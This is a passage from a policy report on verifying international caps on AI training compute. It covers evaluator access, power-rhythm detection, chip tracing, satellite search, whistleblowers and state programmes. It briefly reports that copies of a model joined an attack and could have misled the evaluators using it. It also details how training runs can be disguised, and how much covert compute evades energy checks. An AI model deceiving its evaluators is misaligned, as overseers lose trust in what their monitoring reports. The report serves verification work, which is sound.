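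Control over publication is also disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over embedded evaluators, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to it. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information. The terms of OpenAI's agreements still vary considerably. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that when METR and Redwood tested the system in the summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo's newer agreement lets it explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

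Accenture has a conflict of interest that METR does not. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture therefore stands to lose business if its evaluators' reports put customers off Claude. Anthropic itself says that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

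The more than 200 researchers who signed the letter also ask for protection from retaliation. According to thezvi, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious about telling an assessor about a model that is not on its list.

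### What a rival state would need

Suppose China wanted to confirm that OpenAI had kept to a cap on training compute. Under current arrangements, it could at best read a redacted report on a training run OpenAI had selected, written by an American organisation OpenAI had invited. The US government would presumably be just as reluctant to accept a report on DeepSeek from a Chinese institute DeepSeek had chosen.

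An agreement between the two states would have to give inspectors a right of access that a company cannot withdraw, starting from a model's first internal use. An international body, or both governments together, would appoint and pay the inspectors. They would need the full list of training runs, the job logs to check it against, and the freedom to choose which runs to examine and which staff to question. Their report should go to both governments and identify anything they could not examine.

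The equipment would have to change too. In the summer test, the evaluators worked on OpenAI's devices. For the Hugging Face investigation, they relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the evaluators could not rule out that it was misleading them. A rival state would want inspectors to use computers and analysis software that both sides had checked, and to compare the running model's fingerprint with an earlier commitment so that the developer couldn't substitute a weaker model.

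Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle. Developers already worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and Reuters reports that they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's report partly because the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He would have far more reason to worry about inspectors from a rival state.

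A jointly guarded facility that releases only test results could protect the secrets of a model the verifier already knows about. It would help much less in finding an unknown model, because inspectors would have to read logs and messages and follow up anything odd. As a compromise, inspectors from neutral countries could do the searching and tell the rival state only about discrepancies the developer could not explain. Nobody has tried this with a frontier developer. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, which they said the world lacks.

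## Looking for undeclared training through chips, power and people

A developer can keep a model's weights, outputs and records from a verifier, but training the model still takes chips, electricity and staff, which can reveal a secret run. The verifier can measure what the machines are doing in a data centre it knows about, but it has to find any other site first.

### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results, wait for the slowest chip and start the next step, about once a second. Power draw drops by around 30% during each exchange, which gives it a regular pattern. A chatbot service also uses a lot of electricity, but users' requests start and finish at different times, so its power draw has no such pattern.

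Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a verifier could recognise this rhythm with its own meter on a data centre's supply cable. The rhythm's frequency drifts as chips heat up or develop faults, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. They therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar that follows a tone as its frequency changes.

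The tracker divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each narrow frequency band stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [Σ *L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*<sub>*j*</sub>) − Σ |*k*<sub>*j*</sub> − *k*<sub>*j*−1</sub>|]

*N* is the number of frames, *k*<sub>*j*</sub> is the band that the path occupies in frame *j*, and *L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*<sub>*j*</sub>) is the logarithm of that band's strength relative to the median band. Each move to a neighbouring band subtracts one point from the path's score. A path can still score well by following a strong tone as it drifts, but it gains little by jumping between random peaks.

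With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the tracker's detection rate fell to 33%.

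Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, hid training in 73% of five-minute windows.

A verifier can watch for longer than five minutes, though. For each window, let *p* be the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. The verifier converts *p* into

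*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

and multiplies the results together, raising an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.7, and one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so five of the latter in a row are enough. If the windows are independent, this keeps false alarms to 0.1% of honest operators however long the verifier watches. It caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all the rest would have escaped even with longer observation.

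In a trial with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguised training run needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss. With the same increase, a frontier developer would need almost twice the chip-hours, which would make the run easier to notice in other ways. But a trial on one tiny model is weak evidence that the increase would be the same at frontier scale.

All the power readings were simulated. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulated chatbot traffic themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Other work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, can also have a regular cycle. An alarm would therefore justify asking the operator what was running, but would not prove a violation. If the agreement allows small training runs at the site, the meter's readings would not show whether one of those caused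 the alarm. Some operators may install batteries to protect the grid from these swings in power, in which case the verifier would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

In the simulations, the tracker detected training that made up only a fifth of a facility's load. It would therefore have a good chance of detecting the undeclared model E from the earlier example, which needed about 10,000 chips, if the developer trained it in a known data centre of ordinary size. Model F needed only 100 chips. That is 1% of the load in a 10,000-chip data centre, about the size of the small runs that the simulations treat as normal background.

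### How much hidden work the electricity allows

The rhythm doesn't show how much training took place. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might hope to estimate undeclared work by measuring the total and subtracting what the declared work needed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how well this works on Nvidia A100 chips.

The energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A verifier has to accept an energy total at the high end of this range as honest. If the declared work ran at the low end, the difference could have powered undeclared work.

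Let β be the largest amount of hidden work that the verifier can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. It is the smaller of two limits:

energy: [*h*(*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>) + *o*] / *r*<sub>cov</sub>

time: (1 − *h*) × γ

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and *r*<sub>hi</sub> and *r*<sub>lo</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation uses. The uncertainty about idling and other overhead, *o*, is 0.132 picojoules per operation of capacity. A hidden operation uses at least *r*<sub>cov</sub>, which is 0.51 picojoules in an 8-bit format, and γ is 2 because the chip can do 8-bit work twice as fast.

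The worst case for the verifier is *h* = 0.42. The energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51, or 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16, so the verifier couldn't rule out a whole chip's worth of hidden work. This calculation assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, but when the researchers matched the energy use of an honest and a cheating run on a real chip, they hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity.

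More information lowers β. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The chip was already warm and loaded with data | 0.059 |

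At present, the verifier would struggle to do better than the first row of the table, because nobody has a deployable way to check a chip's clock speed from outside, and re-running the work barely helps without that check. If the verifier can assume that hidden training used 16-bit numbers, as frontier pre-training probably would, the first figure falls to 0.66.

Even the lowest figure could allow a lot of hidden computation in a large cluster. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. If β = 0.059 held for 10,000 of them, the hidden work could reach about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, nearly twice the 10<sup>25</sup> cap in the earlier example. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and offer no version of the formula for a whole facility. Still, it suggests that a verifier should use energy totals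 only to support checks of job logs and re-run training.

### Tracing chips to their owners

A developer could avoid these meters by training at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Counting the chips that nobody can account for is one way to judge how likely this is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million untraced.

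A million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it is high because Model E needed only a hundredth of that number. A verifier also can't tell from ownership where the chips are or what they are being used for. In a separate project limited to large, visible sites, Epoch located facilities that hold 15% of the chips.

Tracking new chips should be easier, because only a few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging. Under an agreement, each chip could be tracked from the factory to a monitored building. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. They suggest inspectors may have to monitor sites as small as about 5,000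 chips.

### Finding a site from outside

When chips have already disappeared from the records, the verifier has to look for the buildings that might house them. Data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten work out how much they stand out at different sizes.

| H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
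| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of commercial buildings in the United States |

A 10,000-chip site fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small looks odd on a satellite image. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container.

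The 10 MW threshold for satellite detection comes from one small study. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The study didn't test sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and four misses don't establish a physical limit. Intelligence agencies, with better images and more analysts, may be able to find smaller sites.

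Electricity records could narrow the search if the utility cooperates. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices. But paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines can also draw steady power at 10 MW, and the US government has identified 137 such mines. To find a 0.1 MW site, the verifier would have to pick out one customer among millions. Electricity records work best alongside overhead imagery, because a building that looks ordinary from above may have unusual electricity use.

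All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements to other checks.

### What a site of a given size could train

A site's size limits the models it can produce. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take them 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 290 days, and the site would draw roughly 10 to 13 MW during that time. The table gives the time for other sizes.

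| Training compute | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

Proposed agreements set caps from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites would help enforce a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, since exceeding it within a year would take about 80,000 chips and 80 MW. A developer could exceed a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in ten months at a 1 MW site that satellites would probably miss. Training model E at such a site would take almost three years.

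Better algorithms move this limit. If they let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>25</sup>, and the developer could train it in the same 290 days with 1,000 chips and about 1 MW. Governments would have to lower a cap written in FLOP to keep restricting the same abilities, and inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how fast this will happen. If the compute needed halved every year, a tenfold reduction would take a little over three years. More efficient chips would add to the problem by fitting the same computing into a smaller building.

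Research into better algorithms is even harder to detect from outside. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But promising ideas often fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them.

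### Evidence from people

A secret project also needs people who know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues point out that such lists leave out many others who might notice a hidden cluster, including builders, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and accountants. If the developer hides the training in a known data centre, the staff who manage its computers may notice.

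A large project is hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it. If 287 people know and decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99<sup>287</sup>, or 94%. With 20 people it is 18%. These figures are probably too high for a carefully run project, because the decisions would not be independent. A developer would choose loyal staff, and they would all face the same threats.

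#### Whistleblowers

Scher suggests paying people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone reporting on their own government might care more about asylum for their family.

Employees also need a way to report violations to the verifier. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office the verifier controls, all for the same length of time, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. An employee who knows of no violation can still help by checking the developer's declaration against their own work. An engineer might notice that the declaration leaves out a cluster they used in March.

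#### Interviews and monitoring

Interviews can expose people who don't intend to report anything, because a group may struggle to tell the same false story. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Lie detectors are more contentious. Scher thinks even an unreliable polygraph result could suggest where to investigate, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie-detection technology because governments could abuse it.

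Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the developer's cooperation. They could follow hiring, chip rentals and published research, and talk to people who know the researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development, which is few enough to monitor. Counting every software engineer would raise the number to tens of millions.

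Researchers at declared companies could face closer supervision. Auditors could work there full time, as government inspectors have at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and software on work computers could scan for forbidden experiments. Inspectors could also review the training code run on monitored clusters. A team that had secretly developed a new method might use one of these clusters for a large run, and an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would be a clue.

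#### How reliable is it?

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The second view seems safer, because the precedents come from finance, chemical weapons and nuclear power, and nobody has measured how often such methods would reveal a secret training run.

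Detection methods that rely on people may become weaker as AI systems take over research. Scher argues that once AI can do most of the work, a secret project will need chips but few or no human experts. Someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre, but fewer people would understand what it was for.

Even if monitoring researchers works, a government could use it to silence critics or stop legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes are less intrusive because they rely on people choosing to come forward, which is a good reason to set them up before anything more invasive.

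#### From a tip to an inspection

A tip is most useful if inspectors can act on it quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal, though no state has ever requested one. An AI agreement with a similar rule would let inspectors visit a suspicious building, count its chips and find out when it opened.

If inspectors knew how many chips an undeclared site held and how long it had been open, they could calculate an upper limit on any training there, even if staff had deleted the model. A site with 1,000 H100s that had been open for 200 days could have performed at most about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> at a realistic 40% of peak speed. If the cap were 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, inspectors could not tell from the chip count alone whether the developer had broken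 it, but they would know that the developer had left a cluster out of its declaration.

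## Secret state programmes and commercial developers

Inspectors can enter a suspicious building only if the state controlling the territory lets them in, and that state may be running the chips inside. Scher lists three kinds of violator that verifiers should prepare for: a government running a secret Manhattan Project for AI, established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and academics working on their own. Model forensics works best on established developers, because they release models. A critic could therefore object that a forensic regime would mainly catch companies that publish their work and miss the state programmes that matter most.

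### The same violation by five actors

To test this objection, suppose five actors each train a copy of model E from the earlier example. The model has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and exceeded the cap of 10<sup>25</sup>. An actor that declares the model claims to have used 5 trillion tokens, which would put the total at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, under the cap. The verifier works for a foreign government and gets no help from any of the five.

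| Actor | Evidence a foreign verifier would have | What forensics could test |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer | Weights, token likelihoods, usually documentation | Parameter count, ancestry, probable teacher |
| Company selling access | Text and sometimes likelihoods, if it accepts customers from the verifier's country | Rough minimum size, probable teacher |
| Company using the model only internally | Published results, leaks, incident reports | Almost nothing |
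| State using a company's model | Contracts, press releases, any public version of the model | The public version only |
| State training its own model | Budgets, large chip purchases, satellite images, intelligence | Nothing, unless weights or text leak |

The open-weight developer gives the verifier the most material, but even in that case forensics would not prove this violation, because the verifier can't detect the missing 15 trillion tokens from the weights. So for a compute cap, the critic overestimates what forensics can prove about companies that release models. The objection is more accurate for rules about a model's ancestors or teachers, because the weights and outputs can show that a statement about those is false.

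A released model might still arouse suspicion by being too capable. Scher suggests testing models for improvements that an agreement's limits should have prevented. If a model clearly outperformed others with similar declared compute, the verifier would have a reason to ask for its training records, but not proof of a violation, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how capable a given amount of training will make a model. The test also requires access to the model, so, as Scher notes, it cannot work when development is entirely secret.

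When a state uses a company's model, nearly all the training may have happened before the state received it. If the company trained E on 20 trillion tokens and then adapted it for the government with another 10 billion, the adaptation was about 0.05% of the total. A verifier who established how the company trained the original would have accounted for almost all the compute without seeing the government's version, but would still know little about how that version behaves or what secret data it was trained on.

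### Models restricted to the US government

Public documents describe several models that only the US government can use. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announces versions of Claude that national security agencies were already using and that nobody outside classified environments can query. According to TechRadar, Anthropic trained them to handle classified material and "refuse less" when doing so.

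In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, now called the War Department, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept sued the department and obtained more than 400 pages of related documents, many heavily redacted, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfare, and these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the department's classified networks.

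In one of the documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A foreign verifier should therefore be cautious about treating a contract as evidence of how a military model behaves, even when the document is genuine.

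The US military's access to commercial AI models widened during 2026. In February, Claude was the only model on its classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military, but only on unclassified systems. The War Department's press release of 1 May, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies that would bring their technology to classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

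The department also has special versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps users' data in its own environment and out of training. This protects the military's secrets, but it also prevents a verifier from finding traces of that data in later public versions of ChatGPT.

From these sources, a foreign verifier can learn that restricted models exist and who supplied them, but not how large they are or how much training they received. Even in the United States, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, raises concerns about what the department tells Congress and the public about its use of AI. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, bases its description of the classified deployments on the department's own announcement, as a foreign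 government with no other source would have to.

### Adapted models and independently trained ones

As far as these descriptions show, the restricted models are commercial models that companies adapted for the government. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the department was considering letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until then, the models could be used on classified data but not trained on it. The department would own the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it.

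Training a military model on classified intelligence reports would make forensic access much harder to negotiate. Some methods use a model's weights to infer what it was trained on, so a state could reasonably fear that handing over the weights would expose the reports. Harack and colleagues call this kind of conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness needed to show compliance may make a state less secure. Inspecting the public version of the model, which would contain no classified data, could help verify a compute cap but would not show what the military version had learned.

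The US government also plans to train models itself as part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. The executive order that launched it, which Lockwood quotes on his website, sets the aim of training "scientific foundation models" on federal datasets. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes a platform on which scientists at national laboratories can train and run large models. Argonne will also host Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips that the U.S. Department of Energy is building with Nvidia and Oracle.

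Solstice would be large enough for a frontier run. If each chip did only as much useful work as an Nvidia H100 at 40% of its peak speed, the machine would reach the 10<sup>25</sup> cap in about three days and finish model E in ten and a half days. But its size is not evidence that anyone will use it for a frontier run. The government has announced both the machine and its scientific purpose, so a verifier would know where to ask for job records.

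Another American initiative, the Super Intelligence Force, is a working group with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cites the Wall Street Journal. It is not a state programme to train AI models, though its name could suggest one.

None of these American sources shows a government agency independently training a general-purpose frontier model. This absence is poor evidence that no such programme exists, because a government would not announce a secret one.

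Reflection, an American start-up, has taken part in a government-supported initiative to develop models for the South Korean market, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The American documents can't show what China's armed forces or intelligence services use, or whether they train their own models. The United States may also look unusually active because journalists there can sue for the release of contracts. A verifier comparing countries should record government-only models outside the United States as "unknown" until it has evidence about them.

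### Why state programmes are harder to reach

A company that keeps a model internal still has customers, investors and competitors, and often wants to publicise its results. A state that trains a model for its intelligence service has no product to sell. It can classify the results, pay for the chips from a secret budget and prosecute employees who talk. It may also control the regulator that would demand records if a company had trained the model.

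States also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, so a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. An intelligence agency that fully complied with a cap might still refuse, because its prompts would reveal what it was investigating. Harack and colleagues therefore design their verification schemes assuming that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even this work. They think verification of AI-enabled weapons will remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

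A verifier relying on forensics would therefore learn least about the actor most able to hide a violation. This is a good argument against using forensics alone, but the American evidence suggests that state programmes are less isolated than the argument implies.

### State dependence on companies

The US military's classified AI has so far come from companies. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department decided to replace it. By 10 September, nearly seven months after Axios described Claude as the only classified option, Michael said the switch to other companies'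 models was about 90% complete.

An official told Vincent that a four-hour job on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This suggests that the department was behind its own suppliers in putting AI to use, at least in unclassified work. It doesn't show that the government's models were weaker, because the department's platform did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. An official using that platform might not know about a secret programme.

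Because of this dependence, inspectors may be able to check a military model without entering a military site. If a company trains a model before adapting it for a government, they could check the original run at the company, using evidence from its engineers, chip records and electricity use. An agreement should therefore cover the training run, whoever uses the model afterwards. If it exempted military models, a developer could escape the cap by finding a military customer.

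A state could avoid this check by training its own model, but it would still need chips and people. Scher names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung among the few companies that make cutting-edge chips. SMIC is Chinese, so a Chinese state programme might have a domestic supplier that foreign inspectors could not easily monitor. A state's dependence on commercial chips helps a verifier more if the state does not control the manufacturer.

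A secret programme would probably also recruit from existing developers. Scher suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to find researchers willing to join. He also suggests that political leaders publicly declare that taking part in such a project is a serious offence, even under orders. He cites as precedent a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration could help if officials started a programme without their leaders' approval, but it would do little if the leaders had ordered it themselves.

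Open-weight models further reduce a state's dependence on commercial developers. A state can download one, fine-tune it and run it on its own computers without a contract or the developer's knowledge. TechSpot notes that the military can inspect and modify Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which makes them easier to adapt for defence. The verifier would also have the original weights, so it could recognise the state's version by its spectrum if a copy leaked. Until then, the verifier might not know the state's version existed.

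### Traces left by use

A government may reveal a restricted model by using it. According to *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, the US military used Claude in the war with Iran and in the operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report identifies the supplier but gives a forensic examiner no text to analyse.

Other uses of a secret model would leave more evidence. If a state used one to write thousands of propaganda posts, investigators could collect the posts and run a test like ATLAS, which recognises families of models by their writing. A strong match to a commercial family would suggest that the state had adapted a model from that family or trained its own model on text from one. If the posts matched no known family, the state might have trained a model independently, or people might have edited the posts. Investigators would first have to establish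 that the state was responsible for the posts.

A model that selects targets or analyses intercepted messages may never produce text that outsiders see. The propaganda that outsiders can see would therefore be a poor sample of a state's models. A state worried about forensics could also write its propaganda with a public model and keep its best model for internal work.

### Intelligence services

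The table of five actors was based on the assumption that the foreign verifier could examine only what actors released or leaked, but an intelligence service could also steal a model. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so a foreign service might obtain the weights of a model that its developer has never mentioned. The service could then count the parameters, check whether the model was derived from an open one and test whether a public model was distilled from it. It would still need training records to calculate the compute used in training.

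Stolen weights would be difficult to use as public evidence. The accused state could call the file a forgery, and to prove otherwise, the service might have to reveal how it got the file. If the developer had already deposited a commitment to the same weights, the matching fingerprint would show that the file was genuine. But a developer hiding a model would have no reason to deposit one. The service might do better to use the file privately to decide where to request an inspection.

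Scher points out that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to use its own technical means of verification, and banned interference with them. Using satellites to measure a data centre's cooling equipment would fit that tradition. Stealing a model, a company's most valuable asset, probably would not, since the thief could use the model as well as examine it.

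Intelligence services may also have access to their own country's unreleased models. According to DiMolfetta (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, wants access to "all" AI models. The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

If the companies agreed, the NSA could collect answers from unreleased American models and use them to test whether a Chinese open-weight model had learned from one. To test whether an American model had learned from an unreleased Chinese one, China would need the American model's outputs and the cooperation of the Chinese model's developer. For the most useful version of the test, it would also need the American model's token likelihoods.

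### Countries that publish weights and countries that do not

To Vima reports that China's leading AI companies concentrate on open models that they intend to export, while most of the top models worldwide are closed. A forensic regime that used only public material would therefore examine many Chinese models in detail, but most leading American ones only through the text they produce. Among American companies, Nvidia also publishes models and Reflection plans to, so the division isn't purely national. A Chinese company that publishes some models may still have stronger ones in reserve.

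Unequal access could make equally honest countries look different. Suppose two countries each have 20 models, and each has made false statements about the ancestry of half of them. The first has published the weights of 16 models and the second of two. If the false statements are spread evenly across published and unpublished models, and the tests detect every false statement about a published model, the verifier will find eight violations by the first country and one by the second. Those totals alone would wrongly suggest that the first country is less honest. The verifier should report violations in eight of the 16 models examined in the first country and one of the two examined in the second, and add that it could not examine four models in the first country and 18 in the second.

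One can only infer how the two governments would view a forensic regime. China could fairly complain that the tests penalised its companies for publishing their models, while American companies avoided scrutiny by keeping their weights secret. It might also expect the United States to use findings of distillation in trade disputes. The United States might welcome a regime that could show when a foreign company had trained on the outputs of American companies' models. It could argue that anyone who publishes a model has accepted that others will examine it.

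China and the United States might reverse their positions if the agreement gave inspectors equal access to every model above a threshold. An open-weight developer loses little by handing over weights that anyone can download, while a closed developer risks exposing its main commercial asset. China might therefore support mandatory deposits of weights, and the United States might resist them. Each government would have an incentive to present as fair whichever rule burdened its own companies less.

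Equal access is the better principle because the threshold would apply to all the models a developer trained, whether or not it published them. It would require more work at closed companies, where jointly guarded facilities could keep the weights secret. Open-weight developers could have fewer inspections of their published models, which would weaken any incentive to publish less. They would still have to give inspectors access to their unreleased models and training records. Otherwise, a country could publish some models for forensic examination while its government secretly ran another.

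## Whether the risk of detection changes what developers release

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run forensic tests on them, while keeping the model internal prevents most of those tests. A developer facing a heavy penalty for breaking a training limit might therefore publish less. No international agreement limits training compute yet, so nobody has seen how developers would react to one. The evidence consists of economic theory and developers' stated reasons for their current releases.

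### Four choices under a training limit

Suppose a developer is considering a model that would exceed the limit. It can train the model and release it, train it and keep it internal, or train it and release only a smaller model distilled from it. It can also comply by not training the model. The expected payoff of each choice is

*V* − *dP*

where *V* is the value of the choice to the developer, *d* is the probability that the verifier detects a violation, and *P* is the penalty. The table uses a penalty of 20 and invented values in the same units. In the last column, the verifier has raised its chance of detecting internal and distilled models to 0.5.

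| Choice | Value | Chance of detection | Payoff | Payoff with better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it internal | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | −6 |
| Release a distilled version | 8 | 0.2 | 4 | −2 |
| Comply | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Releasing the large model earns the developer the most but gives the verifier the most to examine. The developer can instead keep that model on its own servers and release a distilled version, which can serve many of the same customers. The original is then more likely to be detected than if the developer released neither, because the distilled version may carry traces of it.

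Distilling has the highest payoff for the developer, 4, at the original chances of detection. If detection improves, perhaps through deposited checkpoints, distilling and internal use both have negative payoffs, and complying becomes the best option.

Complying gives the developer a higher payoff than a violation whenever *d* is above (*V* − 1)/*P*. That threshold is 0.15 for an internal model, 0.35 for a distilled version and 0.45 for a released model, so the verifier doesn't need to reach 0.5 in every case. But it has to exceed the threshold for each of the three. If it improved only its detection of distilled models, the developer would keep the large model internal, for a payoff of 2.

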